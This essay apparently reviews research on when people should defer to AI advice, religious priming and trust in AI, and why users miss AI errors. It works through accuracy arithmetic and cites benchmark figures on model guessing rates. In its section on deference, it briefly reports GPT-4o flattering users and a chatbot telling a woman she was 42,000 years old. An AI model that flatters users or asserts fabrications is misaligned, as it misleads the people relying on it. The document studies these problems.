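A simple example shows why half-measures can be costly. Suppose a source answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and Dana, working alone, answers 70% correctly. If Dana always accepts the source's answer, she scores 90%. Suppose instead that she sometimes insists on her own answer when they disagree, choosing these occasions at random. If she does this in a share *f* of their disagreements, her score is

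accuracy = 90% − 20% × *f*

This is because, in every 100 questions, the source must be right in 20 more disagreements than Dana is. If she overrules the source in a quarter of their disagreements, she scores 85%, and if she overrules it in half, she scores 80%. Any amount of overruling lowers her score, even if she thinks of it as keeping an open mind.

The example assumes that Dana cannot tell which disagreements she is right about. If her errors are independent of the source's, she and the source will disagree on 34 questions in 100, and she will be right on seven. But suppose she has special knowledge of five of the 34 and is right on four of them. If she overrules the source on those five and accepts its other answers, she gains four correct answers and loses one, which raises her score from 90% to 93%. So her judgment is useful when she has a good reason to trust it on a particular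 question, but a general feeling that she ought to contribute is not enough.

The argument is weaker for numerical estimates, because two people's errors can partly cancel out. Suppose the source's estimates of house prices have a typical error (a standard deviation) of $10,000 and Dana's have one of $20,000. If neither tends to guess too high or too low and their errors are independent, the best weight for Dana's own estimate is

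10² / (10² + 20²) = 0.2

This reduces the typical error to about $8,900, which is lower than the source's alone. But if Dana splits the difference, as people often do with advice, the typical error is about $11,200, which is higher than if she had accepted the source's estimate unchanged.

### When deference is reasonable

Deference is reasonable only if the source really is more reliable than the user, on the kind of question at hand, and has no interest in misleading them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the argument to AI and concludes that people should treat its answers as strong reasons, but not as replacements for all their own. In practice, this means deferring by default to a system with a proven advantage, except in four situations:

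- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated mistakes.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has relevant information that the system probably did not consider.

Lange thinks few current systems meet the standard for default deference. Some medical imaging software comes close because it does one narrow task, has gone through rigorous clinical testing and lets doctors question odd results.

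The condition about conflicts of interest is harder to apply to AI. According to Baril, Zagzebski holds that believing what someone tells you requires trust in their sincerity as well as their accuracy. She argues that we naturally tell the truth unless we have a special reason not to, and that other people are basically like us, so we have some reason to presume they are sincere. This reasoning doesn't extend to a chatbot, which isn't like us in the relevant way. Lange suggests that AI may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because it works without social or economic pressure. The software itself is under no such pressure, but the company that trains it has customers to please. The flattery that critics found in GPT-4o shows that a system can favour answers users want to hear without wanting anything itself.

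A common objection is that pre-emption would oblige people to accept absurd advice. If a doctor who has always been sensible tells you to take 4,000 pills a day, you should refuse. On the rival view that *Preemptive Authority* describes, laypeople always weigh an expert's verdict against their other reasons, so they can reject one that is obviously false. Supporters of pre-emption can also justify refusing, by saying that the doctor has stopped being an authority. On either view, Micky Small should have stopped relying on ChatGPT when it told her she was 42,000 years old. Neither view helps much with mistakes that don't look absurd, which are the ones a layperson most needs to catch.

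McMyler doubts that "authority" is the right word. Authorities in Raz's sense give orders, but someone who merely believes something hasn't told anyone to do anything. This objection applies less to chatbots, because they do tell people things. The arithmetic about accuracy also holds whichever word is used.

Baril raises a more important doubt about deferring on personal questions. Working out one's own moral and religious beliefs may be part of living well, even for someone who would be right more often by deferring. The same could be said of deciding whether to leave a marriage. The argument for deference is therefore strongest for factual questions, although Zagzebski extends it to moral and religious authorities. If she is right, deferring to a religious authority and deferring to a reliable machine can be justified in the same way, so their resemblance doesn't show that either is irrational.

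### When people trust AI too little

People often reject AI advice that is right, which they should rarely do if they regarded AI as godlike. Dzindolet and colleagues found that students made too little use of good advice from a machine, and Logg and colleagues found the same of experienced forecasters.

People working with AI also often do worse than the AI would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. This can happen, as in Dana's example, because a person who is less accurate than the system and cannot tell when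 it is wrong will mostly lower its accuracy.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues found something similar in medicine in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). Fifty doctors worked through written cases with either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. The median scores were 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some of the gap may reflect prompting skill, because the researchers had carefully written the prompt for GPT-4 alone, while the doctors had no training in prompting. But the doctors who had GPT-4 evidently didn't treat it as an oracle, or they would have scored much closer to what it scored alone.

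These results count against the idea that excessive reverence is the usual problem, since many participants would have scored higher if they had trusted the AI more. They don't show that people should stop checking AI. Professionals sometimes follow wrong advice too, and both studies used systems that are now old. As AI improves, a person who overrules it at random loses more accuracy, but the remaining errors also become harder to find.

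### Where the ability runs out

The case for deferring to an AI depends on its being reliable on the question asked, and AI's abilities are very uneven. Even within theoretical physics, results vary with the test. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, gave five models 63 problems that required them to derive published results and 43 that asked what would follow if the theoretical conditions changed. The models fully solved between 49% and 68% of the first set and, without outside sources, between 19% and 74% of the second. Tools helped four of the models complete more of the second set, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained. These results differ from Astra's 49 out of 50 partly because Zhang and colleagues marked each part of a solution, whereas Chandra and colleagues marked only the final answer. Someone who needs a sound derivation as well as the right number should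 be more cautious than Astra's score suggests.

Models fail at some tasks that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, arranged in groups of four closely related versions. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the answers right on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related versions. The paper plots this stricter score for 12 models, the lowest of which got 19%.

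Part of the drop is to be expected, because a model that makes random mistakes on 3% of questions will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). That matters for tasks with many steps, where one mistake can spoil the result. The test also exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than with text. Users would therefore do better to double-check a model's claims about pictures than to be slightly suspicious of everything.

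Models also differ in how often they guess when they lack the correct answer, rather than declining to respond. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

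The rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Converting the rates into results per 100 questions helps show what a user would experience. Artificial Analysis published the accuracy of the two Google models. The figures for Opus follow from its overall score if that score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as it is for the Google models to within rounding.

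| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of its answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |

Of the three models, Opus answers the most questions correctly, but its answers are the least dependable because it guesses more often. A user who judged the models by their number of correct answers would rank them in reverse order of dependability. The questions are deliberately hard, and Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy when it updated the benchmark in October 2026, so all three models would presumably do better on everyday questions.

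Users will also struggle to find a single figure for how reliable a model is. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first put the model's hallucination rate, which is meant to show how often it makes things up, at 4.2%, and that OpenAI changed the figure to 2% later the same day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the model's performance. Artificial Analysis put the same model's rate at 50%. The figures measure different things and may all be correct, but a user who saw only one could trust the model far too much or far too little.

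### A mistake about shape

Many people who overrate AI may judge its average ability correctly but wrongly assume it is that good at everything. Suppose Dana has a source that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. It gets 80 questions all right but only 10 of the other 20, which involve pictures. On her own, Dana gets 70% of each kind right. If she defers on everything, she scores 90%. If she defers on the 80 and uses her own judgment on the picture questions, she gets 14 of those right and scores 94%. Her belief that the source is right 90% of the time is accurate overall but 40 points too high for the picture questions.

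This resembles belief in omniscience because an omniscient being has no gaps in its knowledge. Someone who has watched an AI solve a difficult physics problem may assume that it can also count coffee mugs. They may not believe that it knows everything, but they act as if it had no gaps. Lange worries about a similar mistake, in which users assume from a system's record of success that it has already considered their own reasons. For example, a patient might not mention an allergy because she assumes that such a capable system has already accounted for it.

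Neither mistake has to come from religion. People who can do something hard can usually do something easier. Anyone who can calculate how fluids flow can count mugs, and employers rely on the same pattern when they treat a difficult degree as proof of basic competence. The pattern fails for AI, but users have good reason to expect it after a lifetime of dealing with people. Kelly and colleagues relied on this expectation when they chose their questions, keeping only those that it would seem absurd for such a capable model to get wrong.

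The religious and ordinary explanations predict different mistakes. If people overrate AI because they generalise from hard tasks to easy ones, they should be most overconfident about things anyone competent can do, such as counting objects or reading a clock. If they base their view of AI on their idea of God, they should be most overconfident about secrets and moral matters, including things no competent person could know. Researchers could test this by asking people to predict an AI's success on both kinds of question, before and after watching it solve a hard problem.

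## Whether religion changes how far people rely on AI

If people understand AI partly through their concept of God, thinking about God should change how they treat AI. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning some people to think about God and others to think about something else. Random assignment avoids comparing religious people with non-religious people, who also differ in other ways. These experiments are the most direct test of the divine-template account so far, and for about a year they seemed to show a clear effect.

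### Taking advice after thinking about God

In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 participants. In the main set-up, participants wrote about either God or an unrelated subject, then considered recommendations from an AI or a person on matters such as films, food, mutual funds and dental procedures. Participants thinking about God were more willing to consider the AI's recommendations and relied less on the human ones. Duke University's Fuqua School of Business notes in *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI* that people generally trust human advice more. Thinking about God therefore weakened that preference but did not reverse it.

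To explain their results, Cutright and Karataş proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans are fallible, so human advice loses some of its appeal. Cutright, quoted by the Association of American Universities (AAU), says she had noticed many similarities between technology and religion, but she and Karataş did not end up using these to explain their results. In one experiment, they tested whether the effect arose because God and AI are both mysterious, and found no support for this.

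So even if the effect is real, it is poor evidence for the divine template. Karataş and Cutright's explanation is that people think less of human advisers, not more of AI. If they are right, the effect should appear with any non-human adviser, including a simple formula. Their test of mysteriousness also counts against the oracle argument that AI draws authority from being as inexplicable as divination.

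Karataş and Cutright also analysed data on 53,563 people in 21 countries and found a matching pattern in the use of robo-advisers, which are programs that manage investments. The data cover real financial decisions, but the finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show that religion caused the difference. In a sample this large, even a correlation of 0.01 would be statistically significant, so significance is weak evidence that the pattern matters in practice.

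In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, another team, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), closely repeated the five experiments that had taken place online and found no effect that differed statistically from zero. FORRT's replication database, in its entry *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, gives correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for the first four. A correlation of 0.03 is tiny. It means that a randomly chosen person who had written about God would be more open to AI than a randomly chosen person who had not about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

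Moore and colleagues note that they did not attempt the other three experiments and cannot explain why the original results did not recur. But the five they repeated included one of the two experiments on feeling small and the one on mysteriousness. If thinking about God doesn't change how people respond to AI, neither feeling small nor mysteriousness is needed as an explanation.

### Whether the reply rescues the effect

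In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) suggest that the effect depends on whether participants do the writing task properly and on what they already think of AI. Both suggestions are reasonable. The writing task matters because a participant who types a few careless words about God has hardly thought about God.

However, carelessness would have to be very common to hide a large effect. If the task has no effect on people who ignore it, then

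effect among those who did the task = overall effect / share who did it

A correlation of 0.03 corresponds to a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations between the groups. If only half of the participants did the task properly, the effect on them would be about 0.12, which is still small. An effect of 0.3 could have been hidden this way only if about four in five participants didn't do the task properly. These figures are approximate because of sampling error.

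Dropping everyone who wrote carelessly would not solve the problem either. People who write a thoughtful paragraph about God are probably more religious than those who don't, whereas writing thoughtfully about an unrelated subject has no connection to religiosity. The remaining groups would therefore differ in how religious they were, and random assignment would no longer make them comparable.

The suggestion about existing attitudes is more plausible. Thinking about God can only weaken a preference for human advice in people who have one, and fewer people may have had one by 2024, when many more had used a chatbot. If this is the reason, the effect is limited to people who are still wary of AI, and it matters less as AI becomes familiar. It would also do little to explain why some users revere a chatbot, since they are not reluctant to use it.

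*How thinking about God transforms self recognition and AI preferences* (Hitsuwari, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from Japan on both the writing task and the proposed explanation. Participants wrote about God or about their daily activities, in one study of 168 people and another of 120 Christians and Shintoists. Writing about God made participants feel smaller in both studies, so they evidently took the task seriously. But it did not change how imperfect they thought humans were, or their preferences about AI, which the researchers measured with AI-generated art and investment decisions.

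With samples of this size, the researchers could easily have missed a small effect. They suggest that their results may differ from the American ones for cultural reasons, because their participants may see the divine as close and equal to them rather than absolute. That could be right, but attempts to replicate the American effect have failed, so there may be no difference to explain. The result also counts somewhat against Spatola and Urbanska's expectation that gods and machines would overlap more in Japan, although a preference for AI art measures that overlap rather indirectly.

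The reply therefore gives two reasons why a real effect might not have appeared, but it doesn't re-establish the effect. That would take a new preregistered experiment that measures attitudes to AI beforehand and judges all participants' writing by the same standard, whatever the topic.

### The record of religious priming

Psychologists have had similar trouble with other experiments on reminders of God. In *Anticipating divine protection?*, Kupor, Laurin and Levav (2015) found that such reminders made people more willing to take risks unrelated to morality, especially people who see God as a reliable source of safety. In *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?*, Gervais and colleagues (2020) noted that all nine studies in that paper had statistically significant results. This record is suspicious because even if each study had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, all nine would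 succeed only about 13% of the time (0.8⁹).

Gervais and colleagues repeated two of the nine studies with 1,104 participants. They judged the results in four ways, and none supported the original finding. FORRT's *Anticipating Divine Protection?* lists one other attempt, which came from a collection of student replication projects and also failed.

Laurin, one of the original researchers, later returned to the question with Cindel White and Chloe Dean. In their abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Leap of Faith*, they argue that the original studies and the failed replications both used outdated priming methods that do not work. They first surveyed 264 American Christians and found that they expected God to protect them during risky activities. Those who expected this more strongly were more willing to take risks. The researchers then ran a larger, preregistered experiment. Gamulin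 (2023) reports in *Thinking about God inspires risk-taking for believers, study finds* that participants were more likely to take risks when they thought about God as a benevolent protector.

So thinking about God can probably change a decision, at least when a particular belief gives a reason for it. Someone who believes that God will catch her if she falls has a reason to climb, but it is much less obvious why believing in God would give anyone a reason to take a film recommendation from a computer. The better method is not a good defense of the AI experiments either, because writing about God is already more direct than older methods such as unscrambling sentences that contain religious words, and Moore and colleagues used the same procedures as the original.

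### God, baseball and a robot with keys

Two American experiments measured how much of a mind people saw in a machine, rather than their willingness to take its advice. Baker, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, asked 122 people to write five to eight sentences on either why someone might believe in God or why someone might not. Everyone then watched a 34-second video in which a woman finds a door locked, looks for her keys, hears a noise and turns to see a small robot holding a key ring. On a seven-point scale covering qualities such as intentions, consciousness and emotions, people who had argued for belief gave the robot an average of 2.72, compared with 2.18 among those who had argued against it.

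Taken alone, this looks like mild support for the divine template. But both groups had written about God, so the experiment couldn't show what thinking about God does. Baker and colleagues therefore ran another with 115 people, half of whom argued about whether baseball is America's national sport. They also added questions about more basic abilities, such as recognising objects and making plans. The average ratings of the robot's mind were:

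| Topic | Argued in favour | Argued against |
|---|---|---|
| God | 2.97 | 3.36 |
| Baseball | 2.75 | 3.35 |

This time, people who argued against the proposition saw more mind in the robot than those who argued for it, the reverse of the earlier result. Whether they had written about God or baseball made no significant difference. On the questions that both experiments asked, ratings no longer differed significantly between people who argued for and against. Participants' own religiosity did not directly predict their ratings in either experiment.

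Baker and colleagues accept that these results could fail to confirm that thinking about divine agents makes people see more mind in machines, though they think a stronger task might still show the effect. The groups were small (about 30 people each in the baseball experiment), and the data are from 2016. A robot that fetches keys is also very different from an all-knowing adviser.

### Who asks a chatbot for moral advice

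Surveys can show whether religious people use AI differently, but not whether religion is the cause. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of 348 Americans in March 2025 and 347 others that September. Religious behaviour, measured by how often people prayed and attended services, correlated with how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, at 0.31 in March and 0.33 in September. The correlations were lower, at 0.21 and 0.27, when people simply rated how religious they were.

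These are moderate correlations, and religious behaviour still predicted advice-seeking after Zheng and colleagues adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics. On the seven-point scale, where 1 meant "never" and 7 meant "once a day or more", each extra point of religious behaviour went with about a third of a point more advice-seeking from chatbots. Zheng and colleagues then estimated how much of this relationship ran through other things they had measured:

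| Possible route | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking moral advice from many other sources | 0.226 | 0.162 |
| Seeing AI as a moral authority | 0.067 | 0.081 |
| Open-mindedness on moral issues | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Seeing AI as humanlike | not included | 0.010 |
| Deference to authority in general | not included | −0.006 |
| Relationship not explained by these routes | 0.026 | 0.106 |

Religious people more often sought moral advice from 13 other sources, none of them religious or AI. This was the largest factor in the relationship, accounting for about 70% of it in March and 45% in September. A person who already talks over a dilemma with relatives and friends is likely to try a chatbot too. Zheng and colleagues also found some sign that religious people with better access to other advice used chatbots more, which suggests that they add AI to their other advisers rather than replacing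 them. This finding is tentative because the pattern did not hold for the researchers' other measures of religiosity and interest in AI advice.

Part of the result could come from people overstating how often they do things, since participants reported prayer, AI advice and other advice on the same scale, and anyone inclined to overstate would score high on all three. The question "How often do you seek moral advice?" is also so similar to "How often do you seek moral advice from a chatbot?" that the main route partly restates the finding in broader terms instead of explaining it.

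Perceived authority accounted for about a fifth of the relationship in each survey. It is the factor most relevant to godlike attribution, because participants were judging whether chatbots are "trusted authorities" on moral matters. But the evidence for it is less consistent than the table suggests. After adjustment for age, politics and the other variables, people who were more religious still saw AI as more of a moral authority in March, but the difference in September was small and could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.18).

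Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may see chatbots as moral authorities, much as they already see clergy and religious texts. If so, believers might be drawing on their religion without drawing on their concept of God. People can consult a priest because of his training and office without thinking he is all-knowing. The survey question could not distinguish between respondents who saw a chatbot as like a god, a priest or a well-read friend.

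On its own, seeing AI as humanlike could account for 26% of the relationship in September, but it added nothing in the joint analysis. Anthropomorphism may still play a part, because people who saw chatbots as humanlike also tended to see them as moral authorities (a correlation of 0.55 after accounting for religious behaviour). If a humanlike impression leads people to grant authority, an analysis that treats the two as parallel routes would attribute the whole effect to authority.

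### Religious people's attitudes to AI

Other surveys have found that religious people are more negative about AI. In supplementary analyses for their study of automation and religious decline, Jackson and colleagues examined two existing datasets. Among about 30,200 people around the world, those who considered religion more important had slightly less favourable views of AI and robots (a correlation of −0.08). Among about 4,100 Americans, those who attended services more often were less enthusiastic about computers and robots doing most human work (−0.09). These links are reliable but tiny, since religion accounts for less than 1% of the variation in attitudes. The American question is also as much about jobs as about AI.

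A further supplementary study helps to explain the dislike. Jackson and colleagues asked 498 religious people to rate several fields on seven-point scales. They rated AI and robotics 0.62 to 1.38 points less compatible with religion than biology, chemistry, mathematics or medicine. They also associated AI and robotics more with "playing God", by 0.44 to 0.97 points. Two of the three statements used to measure that association were about the people who work in the field, and the third was about agents with superhuman abilities. So religious people may object to engineers acting like God without thinking the machines are godlike.

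*God or the Machine?* (2026) found a similar pattern. In a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, more religious people were more anxious about AI. Among 411 religious Americans, the more religious were more likely to see it as a threat. Proposed reasons included an aversion to playing God and the belief that God created humans in his own image. In a Pew survey of 5,023 Americans, reported by Church Times, 73% said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith.

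The negative pattern is not universal. Kozak and Fel (*How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, 2024) surveyed 2,098 students in Poland and the United Kingdom on whether they would entrust AI with six jobs, including medical care, legal work and childcare. On a scale from 6 to 30, students who regularly practised a religion averaged 14.2 and those who did not practise averaged 11.7. Practice still predicted trust after Kozak and Fel controlled for nationality, gender and year of study. Belonging to a religion mattered much less, with Christians averaging 12.6 and students with no religion 12.4. Even the students who practised regularly averaged below the midpoint of 18, so they were only less reluctant than the others. In separate work on emotions, Fel and Kozak (2025) found that Christians' feelings about AI were moderate and slightly positive,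 while non-believers' were the most varied and intense.

### How people can dislike AI and still consult it

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because attitude toward AI, use of it and deference to it are different outcomes. For example, a churchgoer might think AI companies are playing God, but still discuss with ChatGPT whether to lend her brother money he may never repay. If she also talks to her sister and her pastor, then follows the pastor's advice, she has a negative attitude toward AI and uses it for moral advice, but does not defer to it. An atheist engineer might admire AI but never ask it or anyone else for moral advice.

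The correlations are compatible too. If religiosity had a correlation of −0.08 with liking AI and 0.31 with seeking its advice in the same group of people, the correlation between liking AI and seeking its advice could still be as high as 0.92. Religiosity's correlation with liking AI is too weak to restrict the others much. The surveys also asked about different things, and someone can worry about robots taking jobs but still find a chatbot helpful in a family quarrel.

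People can also defer to AI advice even when they trust AI less than humans. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones. Participants nevertheless shifted their own moral judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was based on duties and rules rather than consequences. The shift isn't necessarily a mistake, because people may reasonably change their minds when they hear a good argument from a source they distrust.

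None of the surveys of religious people measured deference to AI. Zheng and colleagues say they make no claim about whether people who seek moral advice from chatbots follow it. Karataş and Cutright came closer by measuring willingness to take recommendations, but someone can prefer an AI's choice of film and still notice its errors. It is therefore unknown whether religious people are worse than others at catching an AI's mistakes.

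### Religiosity and the concept of God

Religiosity is also a poor measure of what people think God is like, since atheists have an idea of God too and believers' ideas differ. A survey that records only how often people pray doesn't capture those differences.

If people use their concept of God as a template for understanding AI, believers might rely on AI either more or less. A Christian who notices that a chatbot seems to know everything might trust it as she trusts God, or reject it as an idol because only God should have such knowledge. Both reactions would involve her concept of God, but if they were equally common, they would cancel out in an average, and researchers would find no effect of religion on reliance.

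A defender of the account could also say that the replications failed because most Americans already know the idea of God so well that one more reminder adds nothing. If so, reminders should work best on people who rarely think about God. Without evidence that they do, this defence explains the missing effect but doesn't support the account.

A more specific writing task would be a fairer test. White and colleagues had success when believers thought about one thing God does, protecting people. Researchers could ask some believers to write about God knowing their secret thoughts and others to write about God forgiving them, then ask everyone whether a chatbot or a human stranger could know something they had never told anyone. Both groups would have thought about God, so feeling small could not easily explain a difference between them. If those who wrote about secret thoughts credited the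 chatbot with more private knowledge, but not the stranger, that would be good evidence that believers draw on their concept of God when they judge what a chatbot knows.

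## Whether belief in an AI's knowledge makes users miss its errors

People may overrate an AI's knowledge because of their ideas about gods, people or machines. Researchers can study whether overrating it makes people miss the AI's errors without settling which of these ideas is responsible. But they have to measure both how much each person thinks the AI knows and how many of its wrong answers that person accepts. Many experiments on ordinary users count the wrong answers they accept but don't ask how much they think the AI knows.

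### How a belief could hide an error

Suppose an AI copies the totals from invoices into a company's accounts and gets 10% of them wrong. Two employees, Ruth and Sam, use it. Ruth correctly thinks 10% of the totals are wrong, while Sam thinks only 1% are.

Sam has less reason to check than Ruth does. Suppose a glance at an entry takes one minute and raises doubts about 70% of the wrong totals, and each error found now saves an hour of corrections later. Ruth estimates that 10% of the totals are wrong, so she expects a glance to save 0.10 × 0.7 × 60 = 4.2 minutes on average, which is worth the minute. Sam estimates that 1% are wrong, so he expects to save only 0.42 minutes and skips the glance.

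If the company makes Sam glance at every entry, he can still explain his doubts away. The glance also raises doubts about 10% of the correct totals, for instance when a supplier has sent an unusually large bill. For every 1,000 totals, Ruth and Sam would expect:

| | Ruth (expects 10% wrong) | Sam (expects 1% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong totals that look doubtful | 70 | 7 |
| Correct totals that look doubtful | 90 | 99 |
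| Chance that a doubtful total is wrong | 70 / 160 = 44% | 7 / 106 = 7% |

Suppose Ruth and Sam each open the original invoice only if they think the chance of an error is above 30%. Ruth opens the invoice for every doubtful total and catches 70% of the errors. Sam notices the same oddities but opens no invoices and catches no errors. His reasoning is sound given his estimate that the AI gets 99% of totals right. Opening an occasional invoice out of curiosity might not correct that estimate, because 90 of the 160 doubtful totals are correct.

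With this check and this threshold, anyone who expects fewer than about 5.8% of the totals to be wrong will make the same mistake as Sam and ignore every doubt, even if they don't think the AI is godlike. Someone who thinks the AI is 95% accurate therefore misses as many errors as someone who thinks it is 99.9% accurate. Believing that the AI is omniscient makes a difference only when the evidence is stronger. If a better check raised doubts about 70% of wrong totals and just 1% of correct ones, Sam would put the chance of an error at 41% and open the invoice, while someone certain that the AI never errs would still put it at zero.

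Sam will also give less weight to what he knows himself. Suppose Ruth and Sam each remember, with 95% confidence, that a customer has paid, but the AI reports that the customer has not. If the AI's errors are independent of theirs, and its accuracy on such questions is the same as on totals, Ruth should put the chance that the AI is right at

(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 32%

With Sam's figure of 99% accuracy, the same formula gives 84%. Unlike Ruth, Sam trusts the AI over his own memory. He counts every error he misses as a correct entry, so after six months he may think the AI has a nearly perfect record.

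All this assumes that the check works and that people act on what they believe. Experiments give some reason to doubt both assumptions.

### Seeming intelligent and seeming to feel

Colombatto and colleagues tested whether people who see more of a mind in ChatGPT take more of its advice. Their 410 participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries has the larger or smaller population. After each answer, the researchers showed them a choice described as ChatGPT's, which had come from an earlier participant. They could then change their own answer. Participants rated ChatGPT's mental capacities either before or after this task.

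Participants got 62.7% of the questions right on their own, and the advice was right 62.5% of the time. The advice conflicted with 38.6% of their answers, and they switched in 58.3% of those cases. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often, by about 0.31 percentage points for each point on the 100-point scale. Someone whose rating was one standard deviation (25 points) higher would therefore switch about eight percentage points more often.

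People who credited ChatGPT with more feeling switched less. The coefficient of −1.04 looks larger, but it seems to describe people who credited ChatGPT with almost no intelligence, and its 95% interval runs from −2.04 to −0.04. Colombatto and colleagues call this relationship weak. They suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and so as a poor source of facts. They also note that attributing feeling to an AI might matter more for advice on relationships or mental health.

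The result for intelligence fits the idea that people defer to an AI they think knows a lot, but it doesn't show that they miss more errors. The advice was about as accurate as the participants, so it was right in about half of the disagreements, and switching neither helped nor hurt accuracy on average. Final accuracy was 63.1%. Colombatto and colleagues did not separate switches to right answers from switches to wrong ones. The result is also a correlation, so people might rate ChatGPT as intelligent because they are used to relying on it.

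People who said they trusted ChatGPT's advice more also took more of it, with a correlation of 0.58 for trust on this task and 0.41 for general trust. Those who thought ChatGPT was more conscious also reported more general trust (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not take more of its advice. Participants did not seem to notice how good the advice was, since those who happened to receive more accurate advice accepted no more of it and rated ChatGPT as no more intelligent.

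Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, found a similar split when 58 people talked with a chatbot that showed different combinations of warmth and competence. On a seven-point scale, the most competent versions scored 2.31 points higher on trust than the least competent, while the warmest scored only 0.60 higher than the coldest. Warmth made a difference of 1.31 points to human-likeness, and competence had no significant effect on it. This supports the view that people trust a chatbot more for its apparent ability than for its apparent humanity. But it is reasonable to trust a more capable chatbot, and Kadambi and colleagues did not measure whether anyone accepted the chatbot's mistakes.

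A label can also change how people respond to identical performance. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, had participants watch a person or a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern. Participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 out of 100 and the person's at 46, although the two performed equally well. In a further experiment with 52 people, the odds of changing an answer after conflicting advice were about four times as high when the advice came from a "computer algorithm" as when it came from another participant.

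Colombatto and Fleming then changed people's beliefs directly. They first showed 57 participants two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. In a later phase both were right about 65% of the time, but participants still rated the one with the better history as more confident (59 versus 55). So a belief about accuracy can affect how people interpret later decisions, as the explaining-away step requires. The effect was small, and this experiment did not test whether people accepted more wrong advice. The gap in perceived confidence between machines and humans also disappeared overall when the task was to recognise emotions in faces. This suggests that people overrate machines mainly at tasks they expect machines to do well, as the machine heuristic would predict.

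### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six such questions and could always decline to answer.

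In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. When no money was at stake, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%, so some people must have given up answers they would have got right. One of the experiments also measured participants' confidence, which averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

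A confidence of 76 in answers that are right about 10% of the time is far too high, but it may not come from an inflated view of AI in general. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried the questions on three more advanced models, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right about the others. Someone could therefore reasonably expect an AI to name the colour of a uniform in a popular film correctly, even though the model used in the study was usually wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues did not ask participants what they believed about AI, but they mention two explanations other than trust: having an answer to hand may make committing to one seem less risky, and fluent wording may suppress the uncertainty that would otherwise make people pause.

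Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In Study 3, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Among those with AI, these incentives raised correct answers from 11% to 16% and reduced the number of questions on which they consulted it from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. They still declined only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without AI. By these figures, people with AI lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, while people without it lost about 3 cents. In the next study, the AI's advice appeared automatically, and the results were much the same.

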